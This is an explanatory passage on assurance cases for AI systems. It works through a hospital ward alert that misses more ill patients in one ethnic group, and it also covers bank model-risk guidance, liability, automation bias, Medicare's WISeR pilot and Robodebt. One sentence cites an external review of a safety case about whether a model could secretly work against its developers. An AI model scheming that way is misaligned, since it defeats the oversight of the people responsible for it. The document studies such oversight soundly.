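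- The *context* sets out the conditions under which the goal should hold. No system is safe for everyone everywhere. An airliner, for example, is not safe for an untrained person to fly.
- The *strategy* is the author's way of splitting the goal into smaller claims.
- *Lower-level claims* are the smaller claims, which the author keeps splitting until each is specific enough to test.
- *Evidence* is the test results, records or expert opinions that support the lowest claims.

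The strategy deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets, because if the hospital argued ward by ward, it could show good average results on all 12 wards without mentioning that the alert fails group B on each of them.

Authors often draw the argument as a diagram in *Goal Structuring Notation* (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. Rectangles hold goals and lower claims, parallelograms hold strategies, circles hold evidence, and ovals hold assumptions and justifications. Lines run down from each claim to whatever supports it. A diamond under a claim shows that it is not yet supported, so readers can find the gaps quickly.

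Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) spread as safety cases moved beyond nuclear power. Britain began requiring safety cases from operators of offshore oil and gas installations in 1992, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Feakins and colleagues report that by 2014 about three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN. In this tradition, the regulator sets a goal and the company has to argue that it has met that goal, which suits AI because the technology still has few settled rules.

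A common mistake is to support a broad claim with evidence but no argument connecting the two. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template for AI safety cases for doing this with the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. The hospital would make the same mistake if it went straight from "catches 80% of ill patients in group A" to "is safe for group A". Alerts protect patients only if nurses answer them, so the hospital also needs a claim about how staff respond.

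### York's method for machine learning

Ordinary software has a specification that engineers can check line by line. A machine-learning model takes its behaviour from data, so a safety case has to cover the data and the training as well. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a method for this with six stages. For the ward alert they would be:

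1. **Scope.** The team takes the safety requirements for the whole service and works out which ones the model has to meet, such as finding ill patients early enough for a nurse to act.
2. **Requirements.** It turns them into something measurable, such as a minimum sensitivity in every group.
3. **Data.** It specifies how relevant, complete, accurate and balanced the data must be, then checks them.
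4. **Training.** It trains the model and records why it chose that type of model and those settings.
5. **Verification.** People who are independent of the developers test the model on new data, with plenty of difficult cases.
6. **Deployment.** The team tests the model in the real system and plans how to notice when its assumptions stop being true.

Each stage ends with a template for that part of the argument, which the team fills in with its own evidence. Christopher Burr and David Leslie write in *Ethical Assurance* (2021) that such *argument patterns* save effort, spread good practice and remind people of tasks they might otherwise forget. The whole process produces 34 pieces of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to a car's emergency brake for pedestrians. A failure at one stage can send the team back to an earlier one.

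*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty of the second stage with a car that has to recognise stop signs. The car needs to detect a sign in 95% of video frames when it is within 80 metres, report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. Developers normally measure all three with a single accuracy score. The team therefore sets a minimum score of 0.90, but it also has to show that a model with that score would meet all three requirements. Similarly, a hospital that turned "safe for each group" into "73% sensitivity overall" could not show from that figure alone that the model was safe for each group.

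AMLAS can address differences between groups. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that developers require a model to work across patients of different ethnicity, and they cite a model for predicting kidney injury whose training data came mostly from men (93.6%). But the method covers only the model. It assumes that an earlier safety analysis identified the right requirements, and it requires a separate argument to show this. The American care-management programme could have had a sound AMLAS case for a model that predicted medical costs accurately in every racial group, and still have passed over sick Black patients.

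Doctors and engineers have tried the method on a system that recommends treatment for sepsis and on one that helps diagnose prostate cancer. The NHS has *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*. Paterson and colleagues report that a new hazard emerged after hospitals began using the prostate system, which could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The team had to reopen its hazard analysis even though the model's answer counted as correct.

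### Making fairness the goal

Researchers at York and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, make fairness the main claim that the assurance case must support. In *Fair by design*, Kaas, Burr and colleagues (2024) apply this approach to a model that predicts which patients with type 2 diabetes will develop high blood pressure. They want claims and evidence for every stage of the model's life, from choosing the problem to retiring the model.

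In their review, Kaas and colleagues question two of the developers' choices that a comparison of error rates could easily miss. When a patient's record lacked a value, such as body mass index, the developers filled it in with the average from other patients. This makes patients with incomplete records look more typical than they are, which could hide illness in a group whose records have more gaps. The developers also measured performance with their software's default settings. The reviewers do not call either choice unfair, but they want the developers to justify both.

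They also ask whether the system is fair to clinicians. Hospitals may expect doctors to monitor a model without giving them time to do it, then blame them when the model fails. But some of the proposed evidence is weak, such as using minutes of meetings to show that an appropriately diverse team designed the system. Minutes can prove who attended, but not whether their views changed the design.

Sabuncuoglu and colleagues went further in 2025 and collected some evidence. They examined FinBERT, a language model that labels financial text as positive, negative or neutral. Investors use such labels to judge markets, so a model that misread news from poorer countries could lead them to invest less there. The team set a goal that FinBERT should treat the Global South and the Global North fairly, and split this goal into claims about the data, the model and how people use it. They then tested FinBERT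 on Indian financial news, with 8,987 items in each of the three categories.

| Claim | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The data represent the Global South | Software searched the news for organisations, countries and similar terms | It found them in 5,622 items, but the dataset came with no account of how representative it was |
| The model is fair and accurate across regions | Accuracy on Indian news | 0.57, compared with 0.88 in the model's original test |
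| | Three standard measures of fairness between groups | No significant difference |
| The model treats similar texts alike | Replacing "Europe" with "Asia" or "Africa" in an article about falling car sales | The model called the article positive each time, though the correct label was negative |

Sabuncuoglu and colleagues conclude from the car article that the model has a reliability problem rather than a fairness problem. That is reasonable for one article, because removing a sentence that mentioned 1.68 million new cars changed the answer to negative, so the model was apparently reacting to a large number.

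The fall in accuracy is more troubling for the case. With three equally common categories, guessing would give an accuracy of 0.33, so the model lost more than half of its advantage over guessing when it was applied to Indian news. The lack of a significant difference between groups does not offset this, because a model can do equally badly for every group within one dataset. The accuracy of 0.57 is evidence against the claim that FinBERT is accurate across regions. It does not prove regional bias, because the original test used a different kind of text, labelled by different people. A fair comparison would need similar articles from both regions, labelled in the same way.

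The team calls this exercise a heuristic walkthrough. It illustrates how to set a goal and link test results to it, but the claims cover only part of the system's life. Nobody tracked what investors did with the labels, so the exercise cannot show whether writing the case would have prevented any harm.

### A case for the hospital's alert

The hospital's goal is that version 3.2 of the alert is acceptably safe for each patient group. The context is 12 general adult wards where nurses continue their normal checks. The strategy is to follow the alert from the choice of target to what happens after a mistake, and to require every claim to hold for each group separately.

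The table adds a *defeater* to each claim: a stated reason why the claim might be false or its evidence too weak.

| Claim, for each group | Evidence | Defeater | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Target:** intensive care, cardiac arrest or death identifies the patients the alert should find | Doctors review a random sample of patients' notes | Staff may notice decline later in group B, so some ill patients never reach intensive care | Open |
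| **Data:** the alert receives accurate readings | Comparison of oximeter readings with blood tests | Doctors order blood tests mostly for patients they already worry about | Open |
| **Sensitivity:** the alert catches at least 75% of ill patients, even at the bottom of the margin of error | Bias audit | It catches 60% in group B | Holds for A, fails for B |
| **Staff response:** nurses reach flagged patients in time and keep checking the others | Response times and records of routine checks | Nurses may check unflagged patients less often | Open |
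| **Monitoring:** the hospital would notice if the alert got worse | Regular error counts, with a named person who can switch it off | A small group may have too few ill patients to reveal a decline | Open |
| **Redress:** patients whom the alert fails can get an explanation and a remedy | Complaints, incident reports and what the hospital did about them | Patients rarely know that the alert exists | Open |

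The philosopher John Pollock distinguished *rebutting* defeaters, which give reason to think a claim is false, from *undercutting* defeaters, which give reason to doubt that the evidence supports it. The audit result rebuts the sensitivity claim for group B. Even the top of its margin of error is about 65%, so the claim is false, and more documentation would not change that. The defeater to the target claim undercuts the evidence, because neither group's figure counts ill patients whom staff never noticed.

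The goal covers each group, so the failure for B defeats the whole case, however good the results for A. The goal also requires all six claims to be true, which makes it harder to support than any one of them. If the hospital were 95% sure of each claim, and the doubts were independent, it could be only 74% sure that all six were true.

### Mending the case or narrowing the use

The direct way to fix the assurance case is to repair the alert and test it on new patients. If inaccurate oximeters are the cause, better readings would support both the data claim and the sensitivity claim. If the hospital lowers the threshold instead, the extra false alarms could slow nurses down, so it would have to collect new evidence on staff response even though nobody had changed that part of the service. The assurance case is useful because it shows which other claims depend on the part that changed.

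Until the repair works, the hospital could use the alert only for patients whose oximeter reading a recent blood test has confirmed. This restriction targets the suspected cause, although an oximeter can become inaccurate again after matching a blood test. The hospital would have to test the alert separately on these patients, because the audit covered everyone. Switching the alert off for group B would be a worse restriction, because it would mean giving or refusing a service according to ethnicity, which would probably be unlawful in Britain.

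The hospital could instead make a weaker claim, that adding the alert leaves no group worse off than before. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, say such comparisons are common in AI safety cases because developers often lack a settled right answer to test against. They warn that the existing practice may never have passed a formal safety assessment either.

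Whether the smaller claim is true depends on the nurses. Suppose that without the alert they notice 70% of ill patients in time in both groups, and that with it they respond to every flag. In group A the alert catches 80% of ill patients, so the nurses would reach at least that many. In group B it catches only 60%, so they would need to notice a quarter of the ill patients it misses to get back to 70%. If they trusted the alert so much that they noticed fewer, it would make care safer for group A and more dangerous for group B.

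The hospital can find this out in a trial by recording how often nurses check unflagged patients in each group. It should not rely on a written instruction to carry on as before, since that doesn't show whether nurses do so.

### A separate fairness case or a branch

The case above treats unequal error as a safety problem and puts it in a branch of the safety case. Similarly, under AMLAS, developers should treat a quality such as interpretability as a safety requirement only if they can link it to a safety outcome. Kaas and colleagues instead make fairness a separate goal.

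Fairness claims have more force as a branch of the safety case than in a separate fairness case. If a hospital cannot support the sensitivity claim for group B, it cannot sign the safety case, and the clinical safety officer has to deal with the problem. A separate fairness case might go to another committee, which has no power to stop the alert and may see the case only after the purchase. The two cases would also rely on the same audit, so an update to one could leave the other out of date.

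A fairness branch under a safety goal leaves out unfairness that the goal tolerates, such as a wide gap between two groups that both meet the minimum. The burden on clinicians would also be hard to include unless it led to mistakes. Safety engineers have met this problem before with security. Feakins and colleagues note that safety cases and security cases have mostly stayed separate, despite efforts to combine them.

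The hospital should keep sensitivity by group in the safety case, where failure has consequences, and put its other fairness claims in a short fairness case. Both cases should cite the same evidence. A lender or benefits office needs a different balance, because most of the harm it can do is not physical. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022) proposes assurance cases about an AI system's effects on people's rights, which would suit a benefits office better than a safety case with a short section on fairness.

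### Paperwork mistaken for safety

On 2 September 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The Ministry of Defence and its contractors had produced a safety case for the Nimrod. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that people had treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise because they assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. The main contractor had left about 40% of the hazards open. In Haddon-Cave's view, a competent safety case would have exposed the fire risk and prevented the deaths.

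The Nimrod example is therefore evidence against bad safety cases more than against the method. Still, a method that works only when done properly needs some protection against being done badly. Feakins and colleagues use the term *paper safety* for a case that merely confirms a decision, and they propose building the case from hazard analysis throughout a system's life. They criticise work on safety cases for the most advanced AI because it concentrates on tests before release. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made over years, not because it didn't fail in a test.

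They also point out that two influential 2024 proposals for AI safety cases justify the idea by its use in other industries. Long use is weak evidence on its own, because an industry that writes safety cases can become safer for other reasons.

In the English health service, the more common failure is to have no safety case at all. For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025) sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations. Among the hospital trusts that supplied the data, the median share of digital tools with both required safety cases was 24.5%. Across all the organisations, 70.1% of tools had no documented assurance. These figures cover all digital tools, not just AI. A missing document does not prove that a tool is dangerous, and the study did not assess the quality of the documents that existed.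 NHS England has opened a review of the two standards that require these safety cases, according to HTN's *National review opens to inform revision of digital clinical safety standards*.

An update can also reduce a safety case to paper safety. Lee and colleagues note that many AI products depend on a language model that another company maintains and can change without notice. If the hospital adds such a product to summarise patients' notes, its safety evidence may soon describe an outdated version of the model, so any block on untested updates should cover the language model too. The hospital should also list all open defeaters on the first page, where the person signing the case will see them.

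### Builders arguing for their own product

A developer that writes a safety case usually wants permission to sell the product, and it can choose which evidence to present. After months of arguing that the product is safe, its staff may find it hard to believe anything else. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has criticised safety cases for this kind of effect on people's thinking, and would rather developers concentrated on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risk throughout development. That answers only part of the criticism, because whoever collects the evidence may still want a particular result.

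Lee and colleagues propose that the developer build the case, a government body or accredited third party check it, and a registry keep the approved versions so that others can compare them. Outside reviewers have begun to examine safety cases even for some of the most speculative risks. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), for example, concerns whether a model could secretly work against its developers.

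Another proposal is to have someone write an opposing *risk case*, which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that British defence authorities considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. This history is not a good reason to do without an opponent. The hospital can get much of the benefit by asking someone outside the project, ideally with help from patients in group B, to write defeaters that only that person can close. English rules already require the hospital and the developer to write separate cases, but this is a weak check if the hospital has paid for the alert and copies its evidence from the developer.

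### A goal that evidence cannot prove

An engineer can test whether a brake works, but people disagree about what fairness is. A neat diagram may make a moral choice, such as the 75% minimum, look like an engineering result.

Kaas and colleagues respond that statistics on their own have the same problem, because someone chose the measure and decided what value it should have. An assurance case at least requires that person to give reasons. Even British safety law leaves room for judgement, since it generally requires companies to reduce risk until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

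This reply works only if readers can tell the judgements from the findings. GSN has a separate symbol for justifications, but an author can easily hide a judgement inside a rectangle by writing "sensitivity is adequate for all groups". The hospital should record the 75% minimum as a judgement, with the name of whoever set it, the reasons, and any objections from the patients it affects. Someone who thinks the minimum should be 85% can then dispute that decision without disputing the audit.

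## Assigning responsibility and testing human review

Whoever set the hospital's 75% minimum may have no power to act when the alert falls below it. The hospital therefore has to name who may approve the alert, who may challenge it, who may stop it and who answers for the results. One person should not hold all of these roles, because a medical director who has recommended the alert to the board will be slow to admit it was a mistake.

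| | May approve | May challenge | May stop | Answers for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Head of product safety: the release of each version | Uses the alert was not designed for | A faulty version, in every hospital | Whether the alert performs as its records claim, in each group |
| Hospital | Medical director: use on each ward | An analyst outside the project: the developer's evidence and the hospital's own | Clinical safety officer, or the deputy on duty: the alert on any ward | Chief executive: the choice of alert, its threshold, staffing and training |
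| Clinician | Care for each patient, but not the alert | Any flag that looks wrong, or a missing flag for a patient who looks ill | Their own reliance on the alert; they can ask the safety officer to switch it off | Their own care, given the time and information they had |
| Regulator | Sale, where the law requires approval | Evidence from the developer or the hospital | Sale or use across the country | Its oversight, to ministers and Parliament |

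The safety officer should be able to switch the alert off without the medical director's permission, but should need that permission to switch it back on.

The clinician has the least power over the alert and is closest to the patient when it fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a human operator who takes the blame for a system they barely control, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. If the hospital cut back routine checks because it trusted the alert, and the alert misses a patient, the hospital should be held responsible rather than the nurse who followed the new routine.

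### Model risk management in banks

Since 2011, American banks have had detailed guidance on separating the people who build a model from those who may object to it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks had relied on models that underestimated how many investments could fail together. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, later issued guidance known as SR 11-7. The model risk management it described includes:

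- **An inventory.** The bank lists every model with its purpose, owner, limits and latest validation. Nobody will validate a model that is missing from the list.
- **Independent validation.** The validators check whether the model's theory and data make sense, whether its predictions match what happened, and whether it keeps working.
- **Effective challenge.** Qualified critics look for the model's weaknesses and can get it changed. Under SR 11-7 this depended on their incentives, competence and influence.

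Suppose a validator finds that a credit model underestimates defaults. She has a reason to keep quiet if her bonus depends on the number of loans made, and her report may change nothing if the head of lending can ignore it.

Since the process mainly protects the bank, the lender described earlier, which approved 800 applicants from one group and 200 from another, could still pass validation. A validator might notice the difference only if someone had asked for approval rates by group.

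On 17 April 2026, the agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC's bulletin on the same guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), describes it as most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The old threshold was $1 billion, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The guidance is not enforceable, and the OCC promises that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". It covers only complex models, not simple arithmetic or fixed rules. It also excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because both are new and changing quickly.

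The new guidance keeps validation and effective challenge, but in a looser form. SR 11-7 detailed reporting lines and pay, whereas the agencies now treat the rigour of a review as more important than the reviewer's place in the organisation. Orrick notes complaints that the old guidance had become more prescriptive in practice than regulators intended, especially for small banks. That is a fair reason to shorten it. But who a reviewer works for can affect the rigour of the review, as the experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat found.

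A bank might score applicants with a statistical model and use a language model to summarise their bank statements. The guidance covers the score but not the summary, even though a wrong summary could distort the score. The agencies can still act against unsafe practices and breaches of law, and lending discrimination law applies to both tools. The bank should therefore add the language model to its inventory and name an owner for it. A validator should compare the summaries with the original statements for each group of applicants, then test the credit score using those summaries.

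The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* predicts that bank examiners will still ask how a bank tests and challenges its AI tools. It recommends naming one person, not a committee, to answer for each AI agent.

The agencies said in April that they would ask for information about banks' use of AI "in the near future", but it is unclear whether they have done so. A request for information only collects views, so it would not by itself change a lender's duties.

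### How contracts move liability

A contract can undo a division of responsibility by capping what one party owes. Suppose the hospital pays the developer £200,000 a year for the alert, and their contract caps the developer's liability at 12 months of fees, a limit that American Banker's opinion piece describes in vendor contracts. The alert misses a patient, who is left disabled and wins £3 million from the hospital. The hospital can recover at most £200,000 from the developer, even if the developer's training data caused the miss. The patient did not sign the contract, so they could try to sue the developer directly, but they would have to prove what went wrong inside a product that outsiders cannot inspect.

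Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights took more than 70 written submissions and held ten evidence sessions for *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The report concludes that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to deployers, who often have less power and are not in the best position to spot risks or prevent harm. The committee wants responsibility to rest with those best able to prevent the harm. It recommends, among other measures, an AI Bill, a new regulator, bans on the most dangerous uses, and strong sanctions.

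Two months earlier, by contrast, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, had found that existing law in England and Wales can largely deal with harm from AI without a special liability regime, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). The law firm A&O Shearman reports that the taskforce thinks contracts will probably be the main way to allocate liability, with negligence law filling the gaps. Courts would adapt the existing rules case by case.

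These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because the taskforce was describing the claims people can bring, while the committee was more concerned with who ends up paying and whether injured people get redress. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons warned that opaque systems and long supply chains make it harder to prove who caused a harm. The committee has the stronger case where a small hospital must accept a large developer's standard terms.

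Its principle would make the hospital responsible for some failures too. The developer is best placed to fix poor training data, and the hospital to replace faulty oximeters or put enough nurses on a night shift. The hospital should try to negotiate a contract that divides responsibility the same way, with a much higher liability cap, or no cap, for injuries caused by a false entry in the developer's records.

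### What experiments on human review have found

Deployers often promise that a person makes the final decision. Researchers have repeatedly tested whether that person can catch the system's mistakes. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, either by following it when it is wrong or by overlooking what it fails to mention.

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported an experiment in which students monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some had an automated aid that usually warned them of important events. When the aid missed an event, they responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. A nurse who checks patients less often when an AI system hasn't flagged them could similarly miss a problem that the system missed.

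Expertise only partly protects reviewers from being misled by AI errors. In a 2023 study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms and showed them ratings that supposedly came from AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the supposed AI rating was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%.

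Explaining the AI's advice may not help much either. In another 2023 experiment, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American clinicians written cases of patients with breathing failure. The clinicians' accuracy was 73% without AI and fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. With added images showing what the model had relied on, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the level without AI. The images often pointed to irrelevant features, which should have warned the clinicians.

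Training does not remove the problem either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI diagnosed written cases with help from a language model. Doctors who received some faulty advice scored 73%, compared with 85% for those who received none.

People can also reject good advice. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments in 2024 and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when the people alone were better than the AI. This suggests that review is most useful where reviewers have information the system lacks, such as how a patient looks and sounds. Most of these experiments used artificial tasks with no real consequences, so an organisation needs to test its own reviewers.

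### Testing human review

The override rate, which is how often staff overturn the system, is a common but potentially misleading measure of whether review works. In the earlier benefits example, a model flagged 16 fraudulent claimants and 49 honest ones. A reviewer who decided each case by tossing a coin would have an override rate of about 50%, which would look like evidence of independence. That reviewer would also clear about eight of the fraudulent claimants and leave about 25 honest people under investigation.

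A better test counts both the wrong recommendations that reviewers correct and the right ones that they wrongly overturn:

1. Experts settle the correct answer for a set of old cases without seeing the system's output. The set includes enough of the system's mistakes in each group.
2. The office mixes these cases into reviewers' ordinary work, with the usual time limits and no consequences for the people in them.
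3. It randomly decides which reviewers see the system's recommendation and which do not.
4. It compares the two sets of reviewers for each group, against a minimum it set beforehand.

If reviewers correct 14 of 20 mistakes, or 70%, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way. If they corrected 70 of 100, it would be about nine points.

The hospital cannot safely plant errors in real patients' care, so it would need simulated records for this test, alongside the trial of nurses' routine checks described earlier. *Bias in the Loop* (Ugale, 2026), an article on fraud detection in government, similarly argues that pilots and audits should examine how people use a tool as well as how accurate it is.

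### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Human review is one of the main safeguards in the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model (WISeR), Medicare's pilot of AI for *prior authorisation*, or approving payment for treatments in advance. A clinician must review every denial. Since 1 January 2026, private contractors in six states have reviewed requests for 13 services, including steroid injections in the spine. Medicare says some of these services may be fraudulent, wasteful or of little value to patients.

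Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, announced the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF)'s second release of the pilot's records, more than 800 pages, on 27 October. The letters to four of the six contractors, which Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, quotes at length, were these:

| Contractor | Letter in 2026 | Medicare's complaint | Contractor's reply |
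|---|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 6 February | 459 cases awaited a decision letter, some for 23 days instead of the agreed three | It took "full responsibility" and had fixed most of the causes |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | 20 February | Its online portal had missed an extended deadline; further delay would stop its pay | None released |
| Zyter, Arizona | 27 February | It had sent no decision letters to patients or healthcare providers | The problems were technical and did not affect clinical review |
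| Virtix Health, Washington | 17 March | It had sent blank or incomplete letters and had "denial patterns that raise questions" | None released |

Most of these complaints concern lateness and paperwork. Only the letter to Virtix includes a complaint about the denials themselves. EFF reports that Virtix denied more requests than it approved in the first three months. Medicare later required the company to submit a plan for meeting its 72-hour deadline, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026). About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told Medicare that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready.

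The Texas approval rates mentioned earlier, 62% before human review and 84% after it, come from EFF's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2026), not from these letters. The complaint attributes the rates to officials and cites The Washington Post.

The rise shows that human review changed many results, but it does not prove that the AI was wrong 22 times in 100. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* describes 62% as the approval rate on first submission. The chief medical officer of Cohere Health, the Texas contractor, expected the rate to rise as doctors learned which documents to send, so some requests may have failed because of missing paperwork. The rates also cannot show whether the reviewers were right about the 16% they did not approve, or whether they relied too much on the AI.

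The contractors' pay makes this harder to judge. They receive a share of the money Medicare saves when it does not pay for a treatment, up to 20% according to EFF's complaint. A contractor that received the full 20% for denying a $10,000 procedure would earn $2,000. According to the records, poor quality scores cut payments by only 5% to 10%, so a contractor with poor scores would still earn at least $1,800. The contractor loses its payment if the patient wins an appeal, but that protects only patients who appeal.

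Medicare could test the human review by giving a random sample of requests to clinicians who cannot see the AI's recommendation and have no financial interest in the decision. The sample should include approved requests, since Medicare requires clinician review only for denials. EFF asked for any tests of the software for accuracy or bias, but says how the algorithms work is still largely unknown.

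As Hanson points out, the letters do not establish that patients lost care they needed. But doctors reported patients in pain during the delays, and Washington hospitals said in a survey that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures they had once completed in about two weeks. Congress's audit office found that the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the contractors. If a contractor wrongly denies a treatment, Medicare should still be accountable, because it chose the contractor and decided how to pay it.

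### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme caused serious harm without AI. From 2015, the government compared what welfare recipients reported earning with their annual income in tax records. When the figures differed and the recipient did not supply better evidence, the system often spread the annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from the result. But the law based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight.

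Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging her income over the year would make it look as though she had earned A$500 every fortnight. If her benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar above A$300, the system would calculate an overpayment of A$100 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, and she would be billed A$1,300 although she owed nothing.

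Before Robodebt, staff usually investigated such differences themselves, for example by asking employers for pay records. The scheme shifted that work to recipients, who might have to find payslips from years earlier. Reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week.

Officials had warnings from the start. In late 2014, lawyers in the social services department advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Early in 2015, departmental officials advised the minister, Scott Morrison, in a brief that the scheme would need new legislation. The proposal that reached Cabinet soon afterwards said that it would not. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that averaging did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, but it continued the scheme, and the rulings were not public. That year Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told the head of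 her department that the scheme was charging people money they did not owe. In 2018 an outside law firm advised in a draft that the method was unlawful, but the social services department never had the draft finalised.

The government stopped relying solely on averaging in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a court case over one woman's debt. By then, it had unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 430,000 people.

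In July 2023 a Royal Commission described Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled by not asking why the need for legislation had disappeared, a finding he rejected. Holmes recommended a clear legal framework for automated decisions and a body with the power to audit them. In 2024 the public service commissioner found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct a total of 97 times.

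The government agreed to refund or cancel the debts, and a 2021 class action settlement added A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025, after the Royal Commission's evidence had become public, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

A caseworker who checked each Robodebt calculation would have found the arithmetic correct, because the fault was in the rule. People at several levels challenged the rule but lacked the power to stop it, and those who had that power did not act on the warnings. SR 26-2 would not treat the calculation as a model, because its definition excludes simple arithmetic. A benefits office should therefore include every automated rule in its inventory and name one person who has confirmed that the rule is lawful and another who can suspend it.

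## Monitoring errors by group after deployment

Someone with the power to suspend a system also needs to know when to suspend it. Suppose the hospital's repaired alert passes its retest and catches 80% of the ill patients in group B. That result comes from the patients, software and staff of the test period, all of which will change.

### Why a system that passed can fail later

A model may get worse after deployment because the people it is used on change. The original version of Epic's sepsis model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. If a hospital opens a cancer ward, its sepsis alert could therefore get worse even though the software hasn't changed. Similarly, a lender that starts advertising to students will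 receive applications unlike those its model was trained on.

Software changes can be harder to notice. The developer may release a new version, or the hospital may rename a field in its records, which leaves the alert with blanks instead of oxygen levels. If only a few wards make the change, the failure will mostly affect the groups treated there.

Staff change their habits too. Nurses may check unflagged patients less often, and they may tire of false alarms and stop answering the alert. The alert's own error rates would not show either problem.

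The hardest change to measure occurs when the alert works. Suppose 100 patients will need intensive care unless they are treated early, and the alert flags 80 of them. Nurses treat those 80, and 30 recover on the ward. The hospital's records now show 70 seriously ill patients, of whom the alert flagged 50, so its sensitivity seems to have fallen from 80% to 71%. The 30 recoveries look like false alarms, and a developer who retrained the model on these records would train it to classify similar patients as not at risk.

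### What to log and how to find missed cases

To tell these causes apart, the hospital needs a log that covers every patient, including those the alert never flagged:

- the version and threshold, and the date of any change to either
- the inputs the alert received, including blanks, and the score it gave
- whether a warning reached staff, and what they did about it
- what happened to the patient, including any treatment that may have prevented the outcome
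- the patient's group, in a separate file with restricted access

The EU's AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. That minimum is too short for a lender, because borrowers may default after two years.

The hospital's records still leave out patients whose decline nobody noticed. To estimate how many there are, doctors can read the notes of a random sample of patients the alert didn't flag, without seeing its scores.

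After the repair, the alert would leave 1,500 of group B's 2,000 patients unflagged, including 80 whom the records list as seriously ill. Suppose doctors read the notes of 150 unflagged patients and find two who are seriously ill but not listed as such. That would suggest about 20 such patients among the 1,500, lowering the alert's estimated sensitivity from 80% to 76%. Two cases are weak evidence, though, and the true number could plausibly be from two to about 70. The hospital can narrow this range by repeating the review every quarter and combining the results.

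### Telling a real decline from chance

Suppose a smaller group has 20 seriously ill patients a month and the alert catches 80% of them. It will miss four in an average month, but the number will vary by chance. Even if nothing had changed, it would miss eight or more in about 3% of months. If it missed eight a month for three months, chance would be a poor explanation, because 24 or more misses among 60 patients would occur only about three times in 10,000.

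If the alert's sensitivity has really fallen to 60%, it misses four more ill patients in this group every month while the hospital waits for three months of data. The hospital has to choose between a rule that warns quickly and one that rarely gives false warnings. The last two columns assume that sensitivity falls to 60% at the start of a quarter.

| Rule for raising a warning | False warning within a year | Real fall found in the first month | Real fall found within three months |
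|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or more misses in a month | 32% | 58% | 93% |
| 10 or more misses in a month | 3% | 24% | 57% |
| 20 or more misses in a quarter | 4% | Never | 88% |

The quarterly rule is much better at detecting a real fall than the stricter monthly rule, with nearly the same risk of a false warning, but it cannot give a warning before the quarter ends. The first rule is the fastest, but if the hospital applied it to ten groups of this size, it would expect about four false warnings a year.

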